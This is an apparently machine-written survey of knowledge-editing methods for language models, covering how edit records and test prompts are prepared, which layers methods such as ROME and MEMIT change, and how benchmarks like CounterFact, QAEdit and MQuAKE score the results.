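# Limitations of knowledge-editing workflows for large language models: preparing facts and prompts, choosing layers and judging the result

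## What knowledge editing is and how an edit is made today

Knowledge editing is a group of techniques for changing what a trained language model answers about one fact while leaving the rest of its behaviour unchanged. In the most studied form, an algorithm alters a small share of the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, without retraining the model. The field dates from around 2020. Nearly all of its evidence comes from open models with roughly 1 to 12 billion weights, so its results may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

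A model learns its facts from its training text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *EasyEdit* that this text stops at some date and contains errors and stale statements that the model can repeat. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) compared snapshots of Wikidata, a public database of facts, between February and July 2024 and turned the changes into about 506,000 questions with answers. Across five open models of 7 to 8 billion weights, 82% of the questions went unsolved. Accuracy was lower on facts from 2023 and 2024 and on facts about things that training text rarely mentions, such as who supervised Omar Khayyám's doctorate. A good part of the problem is therefore knowledge that these models never acquired.

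Retraining on fresh text would help, but the Llama 3 models were trained on some 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which is too much to repeat for a single changed fact, such as a company's new chief executive. Fine-tuning, in which the developer continues training on a small set of new examples, takes less computing. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual objections to it: it can still take a lot of computing, and nothing restrains the weights from changing in ways that overwrite older knowledge. A third option is to leave the weights unchanged and put the fact into the prompt, either by hand or with a program that retrieves it from a store of documents. The model then has the fact only while the prompt contains it and does not always follow it, and the prompt has limited room for such additions. A successful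 edit to the weights persists across conversations and adds nothing to the time an answer takes.

### Inside the model

A language model turns each token into a hidden state, a vector of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B), and passes it up through a stack of layers, 32 in that model's case. Every layer adds two things to the hidden state. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part, or MLP layer, adds something it computes from that one token's state. In symbols, the state at layer *l* is

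h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l),

where *a* is the attention contribution and *m* the MLP contribution. From the last token's final hidden state the model computes a probability for every possible next token. After "The Space Needle is in downtown", a model that has the fact gives "Seattle" a high probability.

Editing methods mostly change MLP layers because of an interpretation that Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. In this interpretation, the first of an MLP layer's two weight matrices holds keys and the second holds values. The layer compares the incoming hidden state with every key, and the better a key matches, the more of its value the layer adds to the output. To test the idea, they sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most. Graduate students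 found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. One key responded to text about television shows, another to phrases ending in a range of times. But a row can't be treated as a single fact, because a typical input activated hundreds of keys in a layer at once, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every value in it.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treated the whole second matrix, *W*, as the store. Multiplying *W* by a key vector *k* that stands for a subject, such as the iPhone, gives a value vector *v* = *Wk* that carries what the model has learned about that subject. To edit a fact, their method, ROME, changes *W* in a single layer so that this key returns a new value while other keys return nearly what they did before.

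Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. It equals exp(−average of log *p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that in fact came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had to pick among ten equally likely tokens. If perplexity rises sharply after an edit, the edit has damaged far more than one fact.

### The families of methods

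ROME belongs to the locate-then-edit family, whose methods pick layers believed to hold a fact and rewrite their weights. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) presents MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers and can write thousands of facts at once. AlphaEdit is a later refinement of MEMIT. Constrained fine-tuning trains on the new fact as usual but limits the damage, for instance by changing only one layer and capping how far any weight may move. Trained editors use a second network. In MEND, the best known of these, that network learns to convert the raw fine-tuning gradient (the direction in which training would push the weights) into a more targeted update (*Fast Model Editing at Scale*, 2021). External memories leave the original weights unchanged. GRACE substitutes a stored hidden state when it finds a matching entry in its codebook,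 and WISE keeps adapted copies of weight matrices to use when answering, though some classifications put WISE in a separate group for methods that add parameters. Most of what follows concerns locate-then-edit methods.

### One fact through the three stages

Suppose someone wants a model to answer that Microsoft makes the iPhone. *KEditVis* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage workflow for making such an edit, based on the literature and interviews with four specialists.

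Whoever prepares the edit first changes the triplet (iPhone, made by, Apple) to (iPhone, made by, Microsoft). They then write the edit prompt, "The iPhone is made by", with the target "Microsoft", and test prompts, some whose answers should change and some whose answers should not. The new fact is deliberately false. Meng and colleagues explain that earlier tests often used answers to which the model already assigned a high probability, which made editing look easier than it is. Their collection CounterFact therefore consists of 21,919 false statements to which an unedited model assigns a low probability.

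Then the algorithm rewrites the weights. MEMIT, for example, edits a range of neighbouring layers, usually preset to 4 to 8 in Llama 3 8B and 13 to 17 in GPT-2 XL. It first searches for a hidden state at the last token of "iPhone" that would make the model answer "Microsoft". It then adjusts the MLP weights in each chosen layer, from the lowest to the highest, so that together the changes produce that state.

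In the last stage, a script runs the test prompts through the edited model and reports the percentage of answers that came out as intended.

Many researchers make these edits with EasyEdit, an open-source Python library from Zhejiang University. Its repository, *An Easy-to-use Knowledge Editing Framework for Large Language Models*, tells users to choose a model and a method, load a settings file, supply lists of prompts and targets, add prompts whose answers should not change, and call one function, which returns the scores and the edited model. Wang and colleagues, who built the library, timed ten edits on a Llama model with 7 billion weights. MEMIT took 169 seconds and ROME took 188, with 31 to 33 gigabytes of graphics memory. MEND took about 6 seconds, but its editor network had to be trained separately first.

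The settings file names the layers to change, so the user does not have to choose them. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, applies ROME to GPT-2 XL at the library's default layer and skips causal tracing, the test that ROME's inventors used to choose a layer. *EasyEdit2* (Xu, 2025) introduces the library's successor, a broader framework for steering a model's responses.

### What counts as a good edit

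Studies of knowledge editing tend to report the same four scores, under varying names. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines each as the share of a set of prompts on which the edited model does what it should.

| Score | What it asks | Prompt | Wanted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Does the model give the target on the edit prompt itself? | "The iPhone is made by" | Microsoft |
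| Generalization | Does it give the target on a rewording? | "Which company produces the iPhone?" | Microsoft |
| Locality | Do answers unrelated to the edit stay as they were? | "The iPod is made by" | Apple |
| Portability | Does it use the new fact in conclusions that follow from it? | "The maker of the iPhone has its headquarters in the city of" | Redmond |

The iPod question is a neighbourhood prompt, which concerns a similar subject whose answer should not change. Ren and colleagues define locality by comparing the edited model's answers with its answers before the edit, not with the truth, so an unchanged wrong answer counts as a success.

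Under-editing means that the change fails or holds only for some wordings. For example, the edited model completes "The iPhone is made by" with "Microsoft" but still answers "Apple" when asked "Which company produces the iPhone?" Over-editing means that the change spreads to facts it should have left alone or degrades the text the model generates. Chen and colleagues saw both forms of over-editing when they demonstrated an iPhone edit of this kind. After an edit to layers 6 to 10, the model also attributed the iPod to Microsoft. After a trial edit to layers 6 to 12, one answer repeated "Microsoft" again and again, and the prompt "iPhone is a" produced incoherent sentences.

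An edit can score high on efficacy and still generalize poorly or spoil the answers to neighbourhood prompts. Meng and colleagues compared methods on 2,000 CounterFact records with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They counted a success whenever the wanted answer was more probable than its rival. Plain fine-tuning of one layer reached 100% efficacy and 97% generalization, but success on neighbourhood prompts fell to 10%, from 83% before any edit. Capping how far the weights could move kept efficacy above 99% and brought neighbourhood success back up to 79%, but generalization fell to 48%. ROME scored about 99% on both efficacy and generalization, and 79% on neighbourhood prompts.

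Portability is harder to achieve. In the library's own tests on Llama 2 7B, ROME scored 92% on the edit prompt and 57% on portability. Yao, Chen and colleagues describe how, in use, a model that has learned the name of a company's new chief executive answers the direct question correctly but gives the old name when the same fact comes up inside a story or as one step in a longer question.

### When to edit, and who can

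The specialists whom Chen and colleagues interviewed would edit a model to fix a few errors found after deployment, and would fine-tune it to change many facts. Experiments support fine-tuning for many changes. When Thede and colleagues applied real Wikidata changes to Llama 2 7B one after another, the accuracy of ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred edits. Ordinary fine-tuning of a small set of added weights did better at that scale.

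Fine-tuning's poor reputation as an editing method may also be undeserved. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, noticed that editing studies usually trained on each fact until the model had learned it and never returned to it, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. They instead cycled through the whole set several times, as is standard in fine-tuning. With 1,000 facts, this raised one fine-tuning method's success on the edit prompts from 75% to nearly 100% on Llama 3 8B, and from 41% to 100% on Mistral 7B. With further changes, including a better choice of layer, their version handled 100,000 edits and worked on models with up to 72 billion weights.

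The other alternative to changing weights is retrieval, which works well even for a single fact. In single edits to a reasoning model with 8 billion weights, Ren and colleagues found that a simple retrieval method gave the new answer 85% of the time, compared with 43% for the best weight-changing method. Retrieval slows every answer, but Thede and colleagues found that their version at most doubled the time, even with all half a million facts stored. Present evidence supports rewriting weights only for a handful of facts, when extra delay or a longer prompt is unacceptable.

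Editing also requires access to the model's weights, so anyone can edit an open model, but only the developer can edit a closed one. For GPT-3.5, EasyEdit offers only OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which returns the name of a new model but not its weights. Outsiders who want to correct a closed model must rely on such services or on the prompt.

It is unclear whether any company edits weights in a product on the market. A search of preprints found no documented case, but it did not cover news reports or company announcements. The specialists in the KEditVis interviews call small corrections after deployment common but name no product, and Yao and colleagues judge that significant challenges remain before editing can fully support practical applications.

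## Turning a correction into a triplet and an edit prompt

Before an algorithm can change any weights, someone has to write the correction in a form the algorithm accepts. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces QAEdit, a collection of 19,249 such records. The QAEdit entry on the photographer Grete Stern contains nearly everything an edit and its tests require.

| Field | Content | What needs it |
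|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt | "To whom was Grete Stern married?" | Every method |
| Target | "Horacio Coppola" | Every method |
| Subject | "Grete Stern" | ROME, MEMIT and their relatives |
| Old answer | None in QAEdit | Scores that compare new and old answers |
| Rephrased prompt | "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" | The generalization score |
| Unrelated question and answer | "When was the clock tower built in London?", "1859" | The locality score |

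The triplet's relation has no field of its own, because the word "married" in the edit prompt carries it.

### Why the subject must match the prompt

Fine-tuning needs only the prompt and the target. ROME and MEMIT also need the subject, because they search for a new hidden state at a single position, normally the subject's last token. Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AnyEdit*, write this search as finding the addition δ to the hidden state *h* that makes the target *Y* most probable after the prompt *X*:

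δ = argmin [−log P(*Y* | *X*, with *h* + δ in place of *h*)].

The software finds the position to edit by searching the prompt for the subject string. If the prompt contains "Grete Stern" but the subject field contains "grete stern" or "Ms Stern", the search fails and the algorithm has no position to edit. GPT-4 extracted the subjects for QAEdit, with instructions to copy each one exactly from the question, including capitals.

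In *Everything Is Editable*, Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025) had ROME and MEMIT edit at the last token of the question instead of the last token of the subject. ROME's accuracy on the edited questions fell from 78% to 44%, and MEMIT's from 75% to 38%. On reworded questions, ROME's accuracy fell from 68% to 24%. An edit with ROME's original code can also make the whole model collapse when the subject is a single token at the very start of the prompt.

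No algorithm described so far needs the old answer to run. CounterFact stores it because its scores measure whether the new answer has become more probable than the old one. QAEdit does not need it because its edits cover only questions that the model has just answered wrongly.

### Corrections that do not fit the form

Dates cause problems early in the editing workflow. In *AKEW*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024) built WikiUpdate, a dataset of real changes taken from Wikidata. One record replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as the United Kingdom's head of government and has fields for the start and end dates of each man's term. Liz Truss, who governed between them, is missing because the program compares only the latest holder with the one in office before April 2021. Sunak's end date is blank, but he left office in July 2024, so applying the record now would teach the model an outdated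 fact.

A date in the prompt can also fail to limit the edit. QAEdit includes a question about which award Reza Aslan received in 2014. Deng and colleagues point out that a hidden state contains nothing from later tokens, so the state at "Aslan" is the same whatever year follows. That state alone can't limit an attached edit to 2014.

An edit record has room for only one target, even when a fact has several correct objects. For example, QAEdit includes the question "Who wrote the song the glory of love?", but Billy Hill published a song of that name in 1936, and Peter Cetera and two co-writers had a hit with nearly the same title fifty years later. Whoever prepares the edit has to pick one answer and, ideally, reword the question so that only that answer fits. WikiUpdate's rule for detecting changes has a related weakness, because it treats a newer object as a replacement for the older one.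 This is right for prime ministers, but the rule would also record a replacement when someone took a second job and kept the first.

Sometimes the subject is unclear. The question "Which is the largest saltwater lake in India?" does not name the lake. The editor can mark the description as the subject, or mark "India" and attach the new fact to the country.

A negation such as "The iPhone is not made by Apple" rules out one answer without supplying the new answer that the search for δ needs as its target. The editor therefore has to choose a positive replacement, or write something like "nobody" for a vacant post. *ThinkEval* (Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2025), a framework for testing edits, distinguishes between adding, removing and modifying a fact, and limits its experiments to modifications.

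Most names are longer than one token. A model generates "Horacio Coppola" one token at a time, so the edit has to make each token probable given the ones before it. FT-L, a fine-tuning method that many studies use for comparison, works poorly here. Yang and colleagues explain that it uses the prediction at one position to raise the probability of every token in the target, and that a corrected version, FT-M, trains on the target in the ordinary way. Jiang and colleagues found that two locate-then-edit methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, also got sharply worse once the target passed about 30 tokens. Their explanation is that a change to one hidden state in the prompt has less influence on tokens further along in the answer.

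Finally, one event can change many triplets. When a country gets a new prime minister, for example, the answer to "Who is the prime minister's spouse?" also changes. ELKEN, a benchmark that Baser and colleagues describe, groups its edits by event and has 6,449 factual questions for 1,515 events, or about four each. If the editor writes only the most obvious triplet, the others still imply the old fact. Baser and colleagues edited Llama 3 8B so that Harry Potter's school was Ilvermorny, and the model gave the new answer when asked directly. But it still placed him in Gryffindor, and Gryffindor at Hogwarts. Of 100 such chains of questions, 80 still led back to Hogwarts.

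### The same update as a triplet and as running text

News of a change usually comes in an article, from which a person or program has to extract the triplet. Wu and colleagues measured the effect of this step on editing by presenting the same updates as clean triplets, as passages of running text, and as all the triplets that ChatGPT extracted from those passages. CounterFact's facts are false and have no real source passages, so the researchers had ChatGPT write encyclopedia-style paragraphs, including one that said the truck maker Iveco produces the iPhone 5. They used a second prompt to check that each paragraph conveyed its fact and removed those that did not. For WikiUpdate, they used the opening summaries of Wikipedia articles.

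These are the shares of successful edits on 975 CounterFact facts with GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights.

| Method | Clean triplet | Running text | Extracted triplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 97.33% | 0.07% | 11.49% |
| LoRA (fine-tuning of small added matrices) | 91.59% | 19.28% | 23.39% |
| ROME | 99.80% | Cannot run | 13.95% |
| MEMIT | 91.69% | Cannot run | 10.46% |
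| IKE (new fact and worked examples in the prompt) | 79.18% | 72.72% | 46.97% |

ROME and MEMIT have no score for running text because they can't start without a subject. GPT-J did somewhat better with extracted triplets, at 21% for fine-tuning and 17% for ROME. On Mistral 7B, fine-tuning scored 39%, 1% and 3%, and ROME fell from 76% with clean triplets to 6% with extracted ones. Real updates were harder still. On WikiUpdate with GPT-J, ROME and MEMIT both scored above 99% with clean triplets and just over 2% with ChatGPT's triplets. The study is from 2024 and its models are old, but it shows how much the reported success of these methods depended on someone preparing the triplet well.

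IKE, which changes no weights, had a much smaller drop in performance on running text. It did worse with extracted triplets than with the passage they came from. Wu and colleagues suggest that the many related triplets interfere with its search for the relevant one, so that it might retrieve Sunak's date of birth for a question about the prime minister.

### What automatic extraction gets wrong

ChatGPT extracted about 6 triplets from each CounterFact paragraph and 14 from each WikiUpdate text. The researchers didn't filter these triplets because they wanted to see whether a method could take in several related facts at once, and they worried that a filter would discard the update itself.

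They then examined 100 CounterFact edits on which MEMIT had failed when given extracted triplets. In 14, the extracted triplets did not include the fact. One paragraph described Tamil as the original language of *Stacked*, and ChatGPT returned five triplets about Tamil, the developers and the users, none of which gave the work's language. In another 8, the triplet was too vague to use. For the claim that the programme *Nova* premiered on the History channel, ChatGPT produced (*Nova*, first premiered on, the network in 1974).

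The other 78 were failures of the edit. In 19 the model gave the old answer, and in 59 it gave an irrelevant one, such as "1992" for the city where an airline was founded. Wu and colleagues attribute these failures to the number of triplets written together. This is plausible, since MEMIT succeeded on more than 90% of the facts in the same dataset when it had one clean triplet for each.

Their own example shows another problem. The test question asks who heads the government of the United Kingdom, but the extracted triplet is (Rishi Sunak, has served as, Prime Minister of the United Kingdom). The triplet is true and complete, but its subject and object are the wrong way round for this edit. A method that attaches new facts to the subject would change what the model produces after "Rishi Sunak", and the answer to a question about the United Kingdom might well stay the same.

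ThinkEval relies on people to catch similar errors, although it extracts triplets to build tests, not to make edits. It starts with one triplet, such as (Harry Potter, school, Hogwarts), asks the unedited model the corresponding question, and tells it to reason step by step. A program splits the answer into single statements, and the same model turns each statement into triplets. People then delete false or useless triplets, such as (Harry Potter's education, covered in, series), and add any the model left out, such as (Draco Malfoy, house, Slytherin). Each remaining triplet is used to form a new question, and the cycle repeats.

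The deletions are necessary because models generate false facts while reasoning. When asked for Nicole Richie's spouse, Qwen2.5 7B gave the singer Blake Shelton and a wedding date. The additions are necessary because a model can store a fact but fail to produce it. When Baser and colleagues asked Qwen directly whether Joel Madden was married to Richie, it answered correctly.

A stronger model can take over part of this checking. When GPT-4o judged which triplets to keep, it accepted 71 good ones and 10 bad ones and missed 12 good ones, for a precision of 88% and a recall of 86%. Baser and colleagues estimate that leaving people only the final check would save 70 to 75% of the human effort. About one in eight accepted triplets was wrong, which is tolerable in a draft that someone will review but less so in a list of facts that go straight into a model's weights.

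### Editing from free text

Two methods from 2025 avoid the triplet. The first is UnKE, which Deng and colleagues introduce in *Everything Is Editable*. It needs no subject because it edits at the last token of the question, the only one whose hidden state can contain information from the whole question. UnKE searches for a replacement for that token's hidden state after the seventh layer, one from which the model would generate the entire desired text. It then retrains all the weights of that layer, including attention, until the layer produces the new state. Two penalties limit changes to the layer's output, one on random samples of pre-training text and the other on the earlier tokens of the question.

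Deng and colleagues tested UnKE on passages with false content, using Llama 2 7B. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap of words in the same order between two texts, from 0 to 100. UnKE scored 99 on the original questions and 78 on reworded ones, against 41 and 39 for MEMIT. But UnKE scored only 42 on questions about individual facts in the passage, so the edited model could recite a text almost perfectly without being able to use much of it. The unedited model scored about 94 when the passage was in the prompt. Deng and colleagues call that comparison akin to cheating because the model's own knowledge has not changed, but a user who only wants correct answers may not mind.

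AnyEdit, the second method, addresses the fading influence of a single edited state by cutting the target text into chunks. After each chunk, it edits the hidden state of the last token to make the next chunk probable, given the prompt and the preceding text. A least-squares update then fits the weights to all the new states, as in MEMIT. The procedure can also be added to existing methods, which made them about 25% slower on average (MEMIT went from 16 to 21 seconds per edit on one benchmark).

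On Llama 3 8B and the passages from Deng's group, AnyEdit raised ROUGE-L from 24 to 93, while MEMIT raised it only to 30. Jiang and colleagues also assembled texts of up to 458 tokens, covering poems, code, news, mathematics and chemistry, and AnyEdit held up where the older methods declined. Under-editing still appears in this setting when questions are reworded. On the CounterFact paragraphs from AKEW, AnyEdit's score fell from 96 on the original question to 47 on a reworded one, and UnKE's fell from 96 to 33.

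Both methods remove the need to find a triplet and mark its subject, but someone must still decide what users will ask and write out the full answer the model should give. Neither method can identify which of the model's answers a news article makes obsolete.

### Editing a rule instead of its cases

Some corrections concern a rule from which many facts follow. Suppose a legislature changes the penalty for drivers whose breath alcohol lies between two limits. An editor could write separate records for a driver at 0.56%, a driver at 0.57% and every other level in the range, or could write the rule once and hope that the model applies it. *RuleEdit* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for the second approach, with rules from law, medicine and history. Its mixed set has 9,450 rules and 90,675 cases, so each rule replaces nearly ten records on average.

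Llama 2 7B was taught one rule after another, and its answers were scored by their overlap with the correct ones. After three rules, ROME scored 86 out of 100 on the rules themselves and 95 on the cases derived from them, but three edits are too few to prove much. By the hundredth rule, both scores had fallen to about 6. GRACE, an external memory, still scored 86 on the rules at the end of the test set but only 2 on the cases.

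Zhou and colleagues propose an external memory called RTE. One network compresses each rule into a set of vectors, and a second combines the vectors relevant to a question and feeds them to the unchanged model. At the end of the test set, RTE scored 39 on both rules and cases. This was by far the best result for cases, but still poor for anyone who needs the right penalty. RTE also still needs written cases, because its networks must first train on rules accompanied by examples. For the legal part, GPT-4o-mini wrote the rules, the rewordings and ten cases for each rule.

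### How laborious the work is

The claim that preparing edits is tedious rests largely on interviews with four specialists conducted for KEditVis. QAEdit gives some reason to doubt it for simple questions, because GPT-4 supplied all the subjects and rewordings, and the authors checked only some of the rewordings by hand. However, QAEdit took its questions and answers from existing collections, so the harder part, choosing the question and settling on one correct answer, was already done.

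ThinkEval comes closer to measuring the human time involved. In one run that expanded a single triplet into 83 triplets and 133 chains of questions, human checking took four to five of the roughly fifteen minutes. The researchers did this run themselves, and it produced tests for only one edit, so it gives little idea of how long an editor would need to turn a week's news into records, or how many of those records would be wrong.

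## Writing the prompts that test an edit

Once the record for a one-off correction exists, the person making the edit usually chooses the prompts that will show whether it worked. Researchers who compare methods mostly take their prompts from a benchmark. The workflow that Chen and colleagues describe calls for several prompts of each kind. A small set for the iPhone edit could look like this.

| Kind of prompt | Example | Wanted answer | Failure it catches |
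|---|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt | "The iPhone is made by" | Microsoft | The edit did not take |
| Rewording | "Which company produces the iPhone?" | Microsoft | The edit holds for one wording only |
| Same prompt after unrelated text | "The museum opens at nine. The iPhone is made by" | Microsoft | The edit holds only at the start of a text |
| Neighbourhood prompts | "The iPod is made by", "The iPad is made by" | Apple | The edit spread to similar products |
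| Consequence | "Who leads the company that makes the iPhone?" | Microsoft's chief executive | The model can repeat the new fact but not use it |
| Open prompt | "iPhone is a" | Any sensible description | The edit damaged the model's writing |

An edited model could pass the first three tests while attributing every Apple product to Microsoft, and only the neighbourhood prompts would reveal it. It could also pass the neighbourhood prompts and still name Apple's chief executive as the head of the iPhone's maker. The open prompt has no single right answer, so someone has to read the output, but the longer output can reveal rambling or repetition that a one-word answer would not.

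### How benchmarks produce prompts in bulk

CounterFact's prompts come from sentence templates and Wikidata relations. *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025) reproduces a record that changes the singer Selma Kurz's place of work from Vienna to London. The record has one edit prompt, two rewordings and several neighbourhood prompts about other people who worked in Vienna. A program can find such people by looking up everyone with the same relation and object.

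The rewordings often have unrelated text in front of them. Huang, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *See the Unseen*, quote one that opens with a sentence in which "Yossel goes still and dies" and then asks for the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux. They found very little overlap in wording between CounterFact's edit prompts and its rewordings, even though both state the same fact. The unrelated text accounts for some of that difference. If a model fails on such a prompt, the score can't show whether the new wording or the text before it was the cause, so the iPhone set tests them separately.

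ZsRE, an older collection of questions and answers, gets its rewordings from back-translation, where a program translates a question into another language and back. Each record also has one out-of-scope question to test locality, according to *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026). QAEdit gets its rewordings from GPT-4 and its unrelated questions from ZsRE. Yang and colleagues left out portability because they regard it as a test of reasoning.

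These shortcuts miss some side effects of an edit. QAEdit pairs the question about Grete Stern's husband with one about a London clock tower. The second question would reveal severe damage to the model, but not an edit that also made the model name Horacio Coppola as the husband of other photographers. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts are closer to the edit, but they change the subject and keep the relation, so they wouldn't test other facts about the same subject, such as when the iPhone first went on sale.

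Benchmarks also rarely include prompts for which the new answer is wrong. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited a model to change Danielle Darrieux's native language from French to English. They then gave it the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", and it still answered "English". All nine editing methods they tried failed this kind of test on all four datasets, using Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Teaching the model that her language is *not* English also made it answer "English". Accuracy dropped considerably when the model had to judge whether the new fact was true or false.

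Liu and colleagues conclude that edits link a name to an answer regardless of what the sentence means. This is plausible for methods that edit at the subject's last token, because "not", like the year in the Reza Aslan question, comes after that token and so can't affect the hidden state there. Anyone who uses this test should also run the negated prompts on the unedited model, because a model that generally ignores "not" will fail regardless of the edit.

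### Facts the model already knew

A test can also mislead if the model already gave the right answer before the edit. According to *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025), unedited models often give a high score to the answers that ZsRE treats as new. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2 7B, before any edit, was right on 37% of ZsRE, 47% of a set of recent Wikidata facts and 61% of WikiBio, a set based on biographies. After editing with ROME, it was right on 97% of the Wikidata set, a gain of 50 points.

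CounterFact's false facts avoid this problem, but they can't show whether a method corrects real mistakes. Huang and colleagues therefore built HalluEditBench from errors that each model makes. They took 143,557 triplets on 26 topics from Wikidata and removed those with several correct objects, such as the countries with which Canada has diplomatic relations. A program turned the rest into questions, asked three models and kept the questions each model got wrong, between 12,600 and 14,400 per model. The final tests use about 2,000 of these questions per model, so each model's efficacy before editing is zero.

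Scores were much lower on these questions. FT-M, the corrected fine-tuning method, had scored nearly 100% on the older datasets but corrected only about 60% of the errors of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The choice of questions may not explain the whole drop, since Yang and colleagues found that most of a similar drop came from how earlier studies scored answers.

GPT-4o wrote the other test questions for HalluEditBench, and the researchers checked them by hand. Before editing, the models answered some reworded questions correctly even though they had failed the original question, and several editing methods then lowered accuracy on the rewordings. Most methods also lowered accuracy on questions that require several facts. Without also testing the unedited model, a tester would credit the edit with answers the model already got right and overlook correct answers that the edit made wrong.

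### Consequences and their answer keys

Researchers call the further changes that follow from an edit "ripple effects". Some are wanted, such as a new answer to "Who leads the company that makes the iPhone?", and others are damage. RippleEdits, a 2023 benchmark, tests for both by asking about facts that should change with the edit and about other properties of the same subject that should not. *FisherEdit* (2026) still uses it, alongside CounterFact.

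Multi-hop questions combine several facts. *K-Edit* (2025) gives an example from MQuAKE, the best-known collection of them: "What is the headquarters location for the broadcaster of True Detective?" One edit moves the series from HBO to ABC, another moves ABC from New York to Los Angeles, and the model has to combine the two. In the original study, *MQuAKE* (2023), GPT-J answered 43.4% of such questions correctly before editing and 7.6% after edits with ROME. One explanation, from *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, is that when a question only implies a subject, as with ABC here, the model retrieves the fact from deeper layers than those the methods edit.

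But MQuAKE itself contains many errors. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*, checked its most widely used part, which has 3,000 cases, and a set of 1,868 cases based on real changes. They found several faults:

- **Clashes between cases.** One case makes the actor Kamal Haasan a US citizen, while another depends on his real citizenship. A model that has learned the edit then gets the second case "wrong". With all 3,000 cases edited, 998 had this problem.
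- **Clashes with unedited cases.** When 100 cases were edited and the rest served as a control, 67% of the main set and 76% of the smaller one had wrong answer keys. The original study tested only edited cases, so this fault does not affect its results.
- **Incomplete questions.** GPT-3.5 turned chains of triplets into questions, three per case, and in 672 cases all three left out part of the chain. One chain asks for the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but the questions ask for Mohler's own. An edit to the employer changes the expected answer, and nothing in the question would lead a model to it.
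- **Contradictions and duplicates.** One edit has Nintendo making the Ford Mustang and another has Fiat making it. A few cases appear twice.

Most of these faults make editing look worse than it is, and they lower the scores of good methods more than those of bad ones. With 1,000 cases edited on Vicuna 7B, the auditors' own retrieval method scored 36% on the original set and 57% on the corrected one. A weaker retrieval method scored between 14 and 15% on both.

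The repair is harder for methods that change weights, because a program can hide conflicting edits in an external memory one question at a time but can't hide edits already in the weights. Zhong and colleagues therefore made a separate set of 6,334 cases for these methods. Other researchers have removed the 998 conflicting cases instead. *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (2025) uses that reduced set, which according to the audit still contains the incomplete questions.

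### Finding facts that give the old answer away

Multi-hop questions test whether the model can reach the new answer, while ThinkEval, the framework that produced the Harry Potter chains, tests whether a user can still get the old answer by asking a series of simple questions. Baser and colleagues used it to build KnowGIC, a collection of 1,406 chains of up to five steps.

For each question in a chain, they estimate how often the model gives the original answer. Multiplying these rates gives the strength of the whole chain, *R* before the edit and *R′* after it. The leakage score is a weighted average of the ratios over all chains, where *n* is the number of steps:

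leakage = Σ (*R′*/*R*)/√*n* ÷ Σ 1/√*n*.

Suppose that before the edit the model always placed Harry in Gryffindor and Gryffindor at Hogwarts. If it now places Harry in Gryffindor only 80% of the time but still always places Gryffindor at Hogwarts, that chain's ratio is 0.8. Shorter chains count for more because they imply the old fact more directly. A second score, preservation, measures how well the model keeps related facts about other subjects, such as Gryffindor's place at Hogwarts. These are the results for Llama 3 8B.

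| Method | Efficacy | Leakage (lower is better) | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| MEMIT | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| RECT | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| PRUNE | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| ROME | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.69 |

RECT and PRUNE are locate-then-edit methods designed to limit side effects. ROME and PRUNE have the least leakage but also lose the most related knowledge. Some of their chains therefore probably broke because the model forgot a link it should have kept. ROME shows the same trade-off on Qwen2.5 7B, with leakage of 0.33 and preservation of 0.67. In principle, a method could do well on both scores by changing Harry's house, teachers and classmates, which would break the chains without changing what the model knows about Gryffindor. However, the edit prompt doesn't mention his house, teachers or classmates.

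The collection has only 24 one-step chains, so it probably covers 24 edited facts. If so, a difference of 0.04 in efficacy amounts to a single edit. One of those facts, Harry's school, accounts for 100 of the collection's chains.

### Predicting which facts an edit will disturb

ThinkEval follows connections that a person can recognise. Edits can also disturb facts with no visible connection to the subject, and nobody can write neighbourhood prompts for the whole of a model's knowledge. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, propose a way to choose them, called CLaRE. It runs each fact's prompt through the unedited model and takes the hidden state at the subject's last token, at the last of the layers that earlier work links to stored facts (layer 9 in Llama 3 8B). It then compares two facts by the cosine of the angle between their hidden states:

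CLaRE(*i*, *j*) = *h*ᵢ·*h*ⱼ / (|*h*ᵢ| |*h*ⱼ|).

A value near 1 means the model represents the two facts in nearly the same way, so an edit to one is more likely to disturb the other.

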